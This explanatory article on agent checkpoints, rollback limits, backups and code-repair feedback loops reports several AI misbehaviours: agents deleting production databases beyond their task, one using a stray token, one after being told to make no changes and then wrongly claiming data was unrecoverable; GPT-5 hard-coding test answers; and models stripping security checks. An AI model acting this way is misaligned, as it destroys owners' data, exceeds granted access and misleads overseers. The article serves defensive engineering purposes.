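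### The recovery boundary

*Safe to Resume?*, which examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' work, models an agent system as a set of parts, P₁ to Pₙ, that change independently, such as the conversation, the project files and a running program. A checkpoint records a subset K of those parts, and K is its recovery boundary. Everything outside the agent system, such as a payment company's records or a customer's inbox, is part of the outside world, W.

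After a rollback at time t, the agent resumes from

X̂ = ((sᵢ for every part in K) ⊕ (ρⱼ for every part not in K), W at time t).

Here sᵢ is the saved state of a part inside the boundary, and ρⱼ is whatever state a part outside it is in. The symbol ⊕ combines the two sets of parts. W, the outside world, is always in its current state, so restoring a checkpoint leaves it unchanged even if the checkpoint covers every part of the agent system.

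Before the agent starts work on the billing program, the files are in state F₀, the conversation in C₀, the test database in D₀ and the outside world in W₀. The agent then edits the code, relabels the refunds in the test database and, while testing its fix, emails 30 customers a wrong balance. The state is now F₁, C₁, D₁, W₁. If the checkpoint covers only the files and conversation, a rollback produces F₀, C₀, D₁, W₁.

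After the rollback, the old code runs on relabelled data, a combination that never existed before, and the agent's context has no record of the emails it sent. If the agent tries its fix again, it may email the same 30 customers a second time. The supervisor therefore needs a list of what the rollback did not undo before resuming. The trajectory contains the agent's commands, so the developer should save a copy of it before rewinding the conversation.

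A supervisor can repair some changes outside the boundary more fully than others. The developer can repair the test database with another command and send the customers a correction, but the customers will have read the first email. If the agent published a password, the developer can replace it but can't make the old one secret again. The developer can recover deleted data only if a copy exists somewhere else.

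The next table compares six tools, based on their makers' documentation and, for Cursor, staff replies in its forum. "Not stated" means the documentation doesn't cover the point, and a cautious user should read it as "not restored".

| Tool and date of information | Files | Conversation | File changes by shell commands | File changes by subagents | Databases | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
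| Claude Code, 22 September 2026 | Those changed with its editing tools | Yes, with the files or separately | No | Mostly no | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cursor, guide of November 2025 and replies of spring 2026 | Those the agent changed | Not stated | Not stated | Not fully | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kiro, page dated 17 November 2026 | Those changed with its editing tools | Yes, always with the files | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
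| Replit, 24 August 2026 | All project files | Yes | Yes, in the project | Not stated | Development database, if selected | Not stated |
| Codex with the user's own Git commits, 2 July 2026 | Those in the commit | By a separate function | Yes, if in the commit | Yes, if in the commit | No | No |
| Cline, 30 May 2026 | All project files | Yes, with the files or separately | Yes, in the project | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

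The entries for Codex reflect Git's method of comparing files with a saved version, so it doesn't matter which program changed them. The entries on shell commands for Replit and Cline have a similar explanation, because both tools take snapshots of the whole project. Claude Code and Kiro record changes as their own editing tools make them, so they miss changes made any other way.

Rollback can miss edits made by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task, and this gap is easy to overlook. When a user complained that a rollback in Cursor had left subagents' changes in place, a staff member replied in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that this was a known issue and recommended `git reset`. Claude Code restores a subagent's edits in only one setting, and Anthropic also refers users to Git for the rest.

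OpenCode, another tool, has a more explicit warning from its developers that shell commands can change databases, services and network resources, and that undo reverses none of these effects. By contrast, Cline's guide tells users that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That may be true of a bad edit to a project file, but a checkpoint can't retrieve a sent email or restore a database on another company's servers.

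### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the amount of good work that a rollback discards, but each save takes time. A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. Let c be the time one save takes, T the time between saves and M the average time between errors. An error falls on average halfway between two saves, so a rollback discards T/2 of good work. The cost per minute of agent work is

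c/T + T/(2M),

which is lowest when T = √(2cM).

If a save includes running the tests and takes one minute, and the agent makes an error every two hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 120), or about 15 minutes. If an automatic snapshot takes one second, the best interval is two minutes. It therefore makes sense for a harness to take a snapshot after every few edits while the developer makes tested commits less often.

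The model assumes that the supervisor notices an error at once. If an error goes unnoticed for 40 minutes and the developer saves every 15 minutes, the last two or three checkpoints already contain it. A developer with 20 unlabelled snapshots then has to try several of them to find one without the error.

For this reason, it helps to make changes small enough to check individually and to save after each one passes. In the billing example, the first commit could add a test that reproduces the wrong balance. The second would add the fix once that test and the older ones pass, and the third would tidy the code. If the tidying breaks something, the developer can return to the second commit and keep the fix. The commit message should name the check, because "refund test and 112 others pass" is more useful two hours later than "work in progress".

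Replit's agent follows a similar rule. It creates checkpoints when it completes a feature, after it tests a change, and before it tries to fix a critical problem. Prompt-based checkpoints can serve the same purpose if the developer asks for one unit of work per prompt and checks the result before sending the next.

### Who may restore

Restoring a checkpoint can itself destroy work. If a developer edits a file by hand after Kiro has saved it and then restores the checkpoint, the manual edit is lost. Undo in OpenCode also overwrites the current contents of the affected files. In a shared project, one person's rollback can remove a colleague's work. Replit lets team administrators roll back across other users' sessions and advises them to tell collaborators.

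The safest habit is to commit the current state, mistakes included, before restoring an older one. The developer can then recover anything that the rollback should have kept. After a rollback, Replit similarly lets users move forward again to a later checkpoint, although new edits put the later checkpoints on a separate branch of the history.

An agent can reasonably restore files in a worktree that nobody else uses, and the experiments with AgentRewind depended on agents being able to roll back on their own. Rolling back a shared branch or live database is different because it could undo other people's work, which the agent may not know about.

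Parts of an editor other than the agent can also run destructive Git commands. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Razumovskiy), a user reported that uncommitted changes had vanished during an agent session. Cursor's staff replied that its checkpoints do not use `git stash` or `git reset`, and that a bug elsewhere in the editor appeared to have run them. The changes were probably recoverable from the stash. Committing them and pushing to a server that rejects history rewrites would have protected them.

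Cursor and Gemini CLI store their checkpoints on the same machine as the project, so one mistaken command that clears the user's home folder could delete both.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline of the first 30 hours in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

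The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It came across a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports, from Crane's account, that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full control of the company's Railway account, including the power to delete volumes. Crane said Railway had not warned him of this when he created it.

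The agent assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to staging. It sent a single request, and Railway deleted the production database without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the request deleted them too. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Within ten minutes, Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Many early reports end at that point and describe the data as lost.

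On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News and added that Railway keeps disaster backups as well as the backups its customers can see (6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Both men said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they were in direct contact, but PocketOS and its customers had been without the data for more than a day.

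A Cursor checkpoint could have restored every project file but not the database, which was on Railway's servers. Cursor could not have restored the backups PocketOS was relying on either, and the token used to delete the database also gave access to them. The data was presumably recovered from Railway's disaster backups, which the deletion request had not touched.

### Other losses

Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out Replit in July 2025, reported that its agent had deleted a production database after he told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote on X that it had worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand. Replit's current guide treats the production database separately from ordinary rollback, so the 2025 outcome doesn't show what a rollback would do today.

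In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that backups saved only part of the data and blames the agent's unrestricted permissions. A backup doesn't include data entered after it was made. If a company backs up its database at 02:00 each night and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, the backup is missing 14 hours of entries.

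Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files from a developer's machine in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, in September 2026. That is about 470 files a second, far too fast for an agent editing files one at a time, so a shell command was almost certainly responsible. Claude Code's checkpoints do not track deletions made by shell commands, so they could not have restored the files, even though the files were on the developer's own machine.

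### Why a confession is no safeguard

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed, and that it had neither checked whether the volume was shared nor read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them.

The model wrote the confession after the deletion, in answer to Crane's question. It is a plausible explanation based on the text in the model's context, not a record of what caused the model to send the request. The log of commands is better evidence because it shows which token the agent used, what it read beforehand and what it sent to Railway.

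The rule that the agent quoted was already in its instructions but hadn't prevented the deletion. Strictly speaking, the rule didn't apply, since it covered Git commands and the agent had sent a request to Railway, a hosting company. A more complete rule might have helped, but the agent could still have broken it. If the token had lacked permission to delete volumes, Railway would have refused the request, whatever the model had concluded about staging.

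An admission of fault also changes nothing about the next session. The model stays the same, a new conversation does not contain the apology, and the token works until someone cancels it. The supervisor should also check the agent's statements about the damage by asking the database host or opening the backup. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether he could recover his data, and a false assurance that a backup exists would be worse.

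### Preparations before the agent starts

PocketOS recovered its data because it had a copy that the agent's token could not delete. Every important database needs at least one such backup, stored under an account the agent cannot use. A second copy in the same volume protects against a damaged file, but deleting the volume deletes both copies. Backups should be frequent enough that the business can tolerate losing whatever changed since the last one.

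Developers also have to test the restore procedure. In August 2026 a Cursor user reported, in *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, that the chat window offered no way to restore about 69 checkpoint folders stored on the machine. The agent was able to copy the files back by hand. A developer who tries a rollback on a harmless change before a long session will discover this kind of fault before needing the checkpoints. For a database, the equivalent test is to load the latest backup into an empty copy and count the records.

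Crane had not given the agent permission to delete production data, but he had left a token with that power in a file it could read. In practice, an agent has the permissions of every password and token it can find, so developers should keep production credentials off the machine where it works and give it separate ones that function only in staging. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that in October 2026 an agent also deleted a television show's finished season after receiving access to the production server.

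Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The host hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its existing 48-hour delay to more kinds of deletion. Two days may be too short for a small company. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours have passed. The delay also fails if the agent's token permits immediate erasure.

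Some actions still can't be undone, such as sending money, emailing customers or erasing the last copy of a file. A person needs to approve these beforehand. Testers in Anthropic's experiment readily approved dangerous commands, so another "allow" button among dozens is unlikely to be enough. Crane argued that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent that can send the deletion request can probably type the name too, so a message to a separate device is safer, provided the agent can't read it. The message should state what will be deleted, in which environment and whether another copy exists. In the PocketOS case, the word "production" in such a message would have shown that the agent's assumption was wrong before Railway carried out the deletion.

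## Choosing the error signals the agent receives

A backup lets a developer undo a mistake, but only after someone has noticed it. Automated checks can detect many coding errors, so the agent can try again without waiting for a person. The agent then corrects only what the checks detect, so the choice of checks determines which errors the developer still has to find.

### The automated feedback loop

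In its basic form, the model generates code, the harness checks it and returns any error, and the model revises the code. The harness stops when the check passes or the budget runs out. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, describe one pass through the loop as follows:

- p ~ M_P(ψ)
- f ~ M_F(ψ, p, e)
- r ~ M_P(ψ, p, e, f)

The programming model M_P writes a program p to meet a specification ψ. The harness runs the tests on p and, if one fails, collects the error message e. A feedback model M_F writes an explanation f of the failure, and M_P uses ψ, p, e and f to write a repaired program r. One model often writes both the explanation and the repair in a single reply.

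Suppose a test in the billing project fails with the message "expected 0, got 40" because the code ignores partial refunds. If the model's explanation identifies that cause, its repair will probably change the right line. If its explanation is a rounding error, it will edit the wrong function, even though the error message was accurate.

### What each signal detects

A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code it can't translate. A type checker finds values of the wrong kind, such as a date where the program needs an amount of money. Both usually report the file and line of an error, and both are fast enough to run after every edit. But neither will catch a program that adds a refund instead of subtracting it, because that is valid code. The reported line may also be far from the cause. If the agent changes a function to return text instead of a number, the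 errors may appear in a dozen other places that use the result.

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can catch the wrong balance. They miss any behaviour nobody thought to test. A failed test shows which input produces the wrong result but not necessarily which line is responsible, so Olausson and colleagues added the explanation step.

Telling the agent more precisely where a problem is can make a large difference. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code. In one of them, researchers asked CodeLlama-70B to speed up its own programs. When they gave it only the total time and memory used, the running time rose by 51.9%. When they gave it measurements for each line, the running time fell by 9.6%.

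Static security analysers, such as Semgrep, which Baumann and colleagues used, check code without running it. They can identify the line where a program inserts a customer's text directly into a database command, and the type of weakness. They are much worse at detecting missing code, such as a permission check that the agent has deleted.

Estimates of how much these analysers catch vary widely, and the two here did not come from independent audits. One detector, part of the CyberSecEval benchmark, found 79% of vulnerable samples, and 96% of its warnings were correct, according to its developers. Kadam reports that other researchers later ran it on code extracted from the same benchmark, and that it flagged only 562 of 1,916 vulnerable samples (29%).

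A critic model is a language model that reads the code and comments on it. It can look for problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a refund rule copied into three places, and describe them in ordinary language. But it can also report a fault that doesn't exist or point to the wrong line. One study in Kadam's review found almost no correlation (0.02) between a model's and people's ratings of how readable code was, while in Kadam's own experiment a model's ratings agreed well with the author's (0.79). Because agreement can vary this much, a critic needs checking against human judgement before a developer relies on it.

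Critics also seem to work better alongside other tools. In a comparison of ways to write secure code, groups of models that also used static analysis improved on a single model by up to 47.3%, compared with 8.9% to 22.3% for groups that relied only on each other's comments.

### Early results on self-correction and self-repair

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on reasoning questions rather than code, and found that they became less accurate when they reviewed their answers and tried again without outside information. Several papers that year had reported that models could improve their answers this way. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8%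 to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems pushed it towards other plausible options.

Some earlier studies found gains because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended once an answer was right, so the model could not replace it with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. In programming, a test suite can legitimately play the same role, because developers often have tests before they have a correct program. But the tests protect correct code from further changes only if the code passes them.

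Reviewing an answer also takes more computation than just giving one, so a review method can look better than it is when compared with a single answer. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer. With nine responses, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

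Olausson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for code, testing whether a model solves more problems by repairing its failures or by writing the same number of new programs from scratch. In the main experiment, GPT-4 attempted 300 problems from a collection of programming challenges. When it wrote ten programs and made one repair to each failure, its success rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote only two programs and made ten repairs to each, its success rate was 3% lower than with 22 fresh attempts. Starting from several different programs helped more than repairing one of them many times.

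In a small study, better explanations of the failures improved GPT-4's repairs, which succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with a human programmer's. This suggests that diagnosing the fault was often harder for GPT-4 than writing the fix. GPT-4 is now old, and the problems were short programs with complete tests, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current agents perform on large projects.

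### Comparisons at an equal budget

Three years later, few studies compare repair with fresh attempts at the same cost. Kadam found no study of self-refinement for code quality that made this comparison. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of quality besides the one the method was meant to improve. In the rest, a method that made code more secure might also have made it slower or harder to maintain without anyone noticing.

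Kadam therefore ran ten methods on four models, giving each method the same number of model calls. The main comparison was with best-of-four, in which the model writes four programs independently. The harness discards those that fail the visible tests and picks the remaining program with the fewest serious analyser warnings.

Self-critique left 0.92 to 4.08 fewer maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines than a single attempt, but 4.16 to 5.36 more than choosing the best of four attempts. Its improvement over a single attempt therefore did not justify the extra calls.

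A loop that returned the analysers' findings to the model produced code with 7.51 to 10.51 fewer warnings than best-of-four. But a judging model rated the loop's code lower than best-of-four's for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The feedback apparently helped the models remove the warnings without making the code clearer.

Kadam also compared 66 published methods on one model. Only one, about as many as chance would produce, beat best-of-n (the same approach with a varying number of attempts) on its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse.

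Feedback can also make a strong agent complete fewer tasks. On 113 tasks in real software projects, Claude Opus 5.5 had a success rate of 75.17% in a single run. When it received analyser findings between four runs, the rate fell to 66.24%, a drop larger than the 6.66-point margin of error. When it received comments from a reviewer role, the rate was effectively unchanged at 76.55%. No method made a clear difference to the other three models on these tasks.

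Kadam's paper is a single-author preprint that used a language model for much of the screening and data extraction. The experiment matched the number of calls, not the amount of text the models processed, so some methods may still have used more computation. Its results nevertheless agree with the earlier finding that a repair loop should be compared with several fresh attempts, not just one.

### When wrong code passes the tests

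A false pass occurs when a check accepts wrong code. The loop then stops, and the agent reports success. Tests the agent writes for itself are especially prone to false passes because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests, as when the billing agent wrongly treated refunds as negative.

Kadam cites a false-pass rate of 16.3% for the tests that Reflexion, an early self-correction method, generated for a set of Python problems. A model may also write code to pass a test without solving the task, for instance by returning the expected answer for the test's input. On a benchmark designed to detect this, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. This result shows why an agent should not be able to change the tests used to evaluate its work, although it doesn't measure how often cheating occurs in ordinary work.

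False passes accumulate when an agent retries. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches (proposed code changes), of which 60 are correct. The tests pass every correct patch and a quarter of the 40 wrong ones, so they reject 30. The agent retries those 30 and gets half of them right.

| Stage | Patches tried | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
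| Retry | 30 | 15 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Final result | – | 75 | 13.75 | 11.25 |

After the first attempt, 10 of the 70 accepted patches (14.3%) are wrong. After the retry, 13.75 of 88.75 (15.5%) are wrong. The retry adds 15 correct patches but makes an accepted patch slightly less likely to be correct.

The reason is that the retried patches are harder cases. If q is the share of patches that are correct and f is the share of wrong patches that pass, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

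(1 − q)f / [q + (1 − q)f].

With f at 25%, this gives 14.3% when q is 60% and 20% when q is 50%. The overall share of wrong patches therefore rises whenever the agent does worse on the retry than on the first try, and would fall if it did better.

The false-pass rate may also rise on the retry, because the agent has seen which test failed and may fit its code to that test. If half of the wrong patches from the retry pass instead of a quarter, 17.5 of 92.5 accepted patches are wrong, or 18.9%. Improving the tests reduces the share of accepted patches that are wrong by more than this increase. If only 5% of wrong patches pass in either round, 3.2% of accepted patches are wrong after the first attempt and 3.6% after the retry.

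Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable, which the example ignores by treating a patch as simply right or wrong. In one user study in Kadam's review, human reviewers rejected 55.11% of revisions that had satisfied a static analyser. In Kadam's 2026 tests on the SusVibes benchmark, leading models' pass rates were about 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. On another benchmark, FrontierCode, a model judged code against a rubric for readability, documentation and similar qualities, and the penalty for poor quality was only 1.25 to 7.59 points. A project maintainer deciding whether to accept a change might judge differently from a model applying a rubric, so the FrontierCode penalty may understate how much working code a maintainer would reject.

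### Security over repeated rounds

An agent that keeps revising working code can remove protections that no test covers. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that static analysers and experts had found to be free of vulnerabilities. For each of four kinds of request, they asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, with no human review between rounds. This produced 400 revised programs.

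Shukla and colleagues report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had none, so the increase must be measured from some later point, which they don't specify. Their average counts are easier to interpret. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

In one sequence, GPT-4o was asked to improve the performance of a function that allocates memory. In the first round, it removed a check that kept the program within its allotted memory. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which could use memory after releasing it. Each change fit the request for speed, but the request did not specify which protections to keep.

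*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java tasks. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, giving 96 sequences. In 43.7% of them, a static analyser found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. This still happened in 28.6% of the sequences where GPT-4o was asked to improve security.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Sequences that got worse in Chen and colleagues' study | Average lines changed in Chen and colleagues' study |
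|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% | 79.6 |
| Improve the code in general | 67 | 44.5% | 60.5 |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% | 40.6 |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% | 36.4 |

The percentages in the table are approximate. With 24 sequences for each request, they should average 43.7%, but they average 41.0%.

Asking for better security did the least damage in both studies but was still not safe. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, security improved overall in 27% of the rounds that asked for it, mostly in the first three rounds. In later rounds, GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own faulty versions or added layers of protection that did not work together.

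### Do specific findings prevent the damage?

Returning specific security findings worked better in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025). Five open models wrote programs for 1,404 requests in eight programming languages. After each attempt, the researchers returned the code with any weaknesses that the CyberSecEval detector had found and a record of earlier attempts. The average share of programs rated secure rose from 70.74% to 79.43% over three rounds, with gains of 6.00 percentage points in the first round, 1.66 in the second and 1.03 in the third.

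The three studies don't isolate the effect of giving the model specific findings instead of open requests to "improve" the code. Specific findings may help because they give the model a problem to fix, while open requests may encourage unnecessary changes, but the studies also differed in other ways. Shukla and colleagues began with secure programs, which could only stay the same or get worse. In Datta and colleagues' study, about 29% of the first programs were insecure, so many needed repair. Datta and colleagues also asked for minimal, targeted changes, which may have prevented some damage regardless of the findings.

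The scores may exaggerate the improvement too. The same detector provided the feedback and judged the result, and the researchers did not test whether the programs still worked. A model could therefore score well by deleting the insecure part of a program. The researchers also counted incomplete code as insecure, so in some apparent repairs the model may only have finished code it had left incomplete.

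General requests caused fewer problems than feature requests in both studies, even though the feature requests were more specific, which also complicates the explanation. Adding a feature usually means writing new code, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. The benefit probably comes from having a specific fault to fix and a reason to leave the rest alone, rather than from specific wording in itself.

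Kadam's experiment is a better test of returning findings, because each model worked on the same tasks under every method. The next table shows the percentage of programs that were both working and secure on CWEval, a benchmark that checks security by running the code. Every method except the single attempt could use up to four calls.

| Method | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
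|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 74.85 | 45.02 | 49.48 | 47.28 |
| Self-critique | 71.67 | 47.21 | 47.99 | 46.90 |
| Comments from a reviewer role | 73.22 | 48.52 | 48.69 | 49.45 |
| Analyser findings returned | 79.89 | 53.07 | 56.32 | 52.70 |
| Best-of-four | 78.17 | 48.10 | 55.42 | 50.38 |

Of these methods, returning the analysers' findings gave the highest score on every model, 5.8 to 8.3 points above self-critique, which supports the idea that outside findings are more useful than the model's own criticism. But its lead over best-of-four was at most 5 points, within the margin of error on each model, so a developer may get nearly as much benefit from using the findings to choose among four programs.

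### Rejecting a change is not the same as explaining the fault

A harness can also use a check as a gate that rejects a bad revision and keeps the previous version. Chen and colleagues compared several gates using the small model GPT-5-Nano. They had Claude Opus 4.5 look for security problems the static analyser had missed, such as deleted protections.

| Safeguard | Sequences with more hidden security problems |
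|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Reject new analyser warnings | 20.8% |
| Reject test failures | 22.9% |
| Reject both | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 2.1% |

With the analyser gate, no sequence ended with more serious warnings than it started with, but hidden problems were more common than without the gate. In one example, a user asked the model to simplify code, and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The analyser raised no warning because the remaining database command matched none of its patterns.

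Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their figures don't support this, because the model changed about as many lines with the analyser gate (71,348) as without it (71,998). With the test gate it changed only 40,977 lines, yet the rate of hidden problems was highest. If the percentages are each out of 96 sequences, as they appear to be, the number of sequences with hidden problems rose from 12 without the analyser gate to 20 with it, which could be chance. It is safer to conclude only that the analyser gate failed to prevent hidden damage.

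The full system also identifies protective code, such as input validation and permission checks, and rejects revisions that remove it. It limits the size of each change and gives the model the reason for each rejection. Chen and colleagues didn't remove parts individually to measure the effect on hidden problems, so it is unclear which part helped most. The extra protection reduced the share of requested changes the agent completed, from 100% with no gates to 77.14%.

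For other models in the same study, the analyser's results differed greatly from the reviewer's. Serious analyser warnings increased in 10.5% of GPT-5-Nano's sequences, while Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the reviewer, found that reliability problems had increased in 42.5%. These problems included unfinished functions and programs that failed to release files or memory. The corresponding figures were 6.2% and 52.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.2% and 46.9% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate of new warnings but not of new reliability problems, so ranking models by warnings alone could mislead a developer.

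### Combining signals

In one design from Kadam's review, the harness marks a few security and maintainability problems next to the relevant lines after each attempt. It keeps the agent's revision only if the revision passes the tests and the overall score does not get worse. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, while the share that worked rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

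Kadam's version of this loop preserved correctness less well. On HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems, it scored 5 to 10 points below a single attempt on three of four models, even though it kept a revision only if the visible tests passed. The loss did not appear on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. The older problems may have been in the training data, or the strongest models may have had little room to improve on them, so it is unclear how much the loop reduces correctness.

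In the billing project, the developer could run the compiler and type checker after every edit, then the existing tests, then a static analyser on the changed files, and give the agent the exact error messages. In the studies Kadam reviewed, raw findings from one analyser helped every model, whereas having a model rewrite another analyser's reports in plain language added only 1% to 2%.

The developer should also keep some refund cases that the agent never sees and run them once the visible tests pass. If the agent's code passes the visible tests but fails several of the hidden ones, the visible tests are too weak or the agent has fitted its code to them. Reviewing the deleted lines separately would help the developer catch removed validation and permission checks, which can be missed when reading only the remaining code.

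The harness also needs to limit the number of feedback rounds. Datta and colleagues recommend one round of security feedback by default, and more only for programs that still have warnings. They advise stopping when further rounds bring little improvement or when new faults become nearly as common as repairs. For open-ended improvement, where no particular finding shows that the work is done, Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code.

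## Why agents miss their own errors and report success

When every check passes, or the developer has set up none, the agent decides for itself whether the work is finished. It then has to find any remaining errors by rereading its own work. GPT-4 became less accurate when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its answers. The model may have lacked the knowledge to see its errors, or it may have had the knowledge and failed to use it.

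If the model could detect its error under other circumstances, a fresh session or a different prompt may be enough to expose it. Otherwise, someone has to supply new information, such as a failing test.

### The same error in the model's reply and in the user's message

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated the two explanations by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply must have the knowledge it needs.

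In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 to 2 when the user had written it, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 was in its own reply.

The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one and 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning error. Another 448 mathematics problems contain errors that language models had made without prompting. Tsui defines the blind spot as

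blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own reply) / P(correct | same error in user's message).

P is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both conditions, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the error and 42.7% when the error was in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.572, or 57.2%.

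The average blind spot for 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5%. It was smaller but still large for two stronger commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's blind spot was larger on the trivial questions than on the multi-step problems, where it was about a third, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot. Some open models can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison within the same model. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on.

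Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer had nearly the same effect. When Tsui did this and let the model continue, the average blind spot of the 14 models fell by 89.3%. On the school mathematics problems, the models recovered from 79.6% of the errors in their own replies, compared with 18.3% without the word and 88.1% when the user had made the error. "But" and "However" helped less, at about 60%.

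However, every reply in this test was wrong. In ordinary use, a harness has no way to identify the replies with errors, so it would have to add "Wait" to the correct ones too. Some of the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments changed correct answers when reviewing them, so the 89.3% figure probably overstates the net benefit.

### Moving a claim out of the model's thoughts

A chat model's context is divided into messages, each labelled with a role such as user, tool or the model itself. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how much this label matters. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a block of the model's own thoughts and asked the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory.

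The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. The next table shows how often models explicitly rejected the wrong claim in eight of them.

| Model and task | Claim only in the model's thoughts | Copy under the most effective external label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 70.0% |
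| Qwen2.5 72B, logic puzzles | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% |

The best external label raised the rate by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of the 12 combinations. The increase was not significant for gpt-oss-20B, whose rate was already high and had little room to improve.

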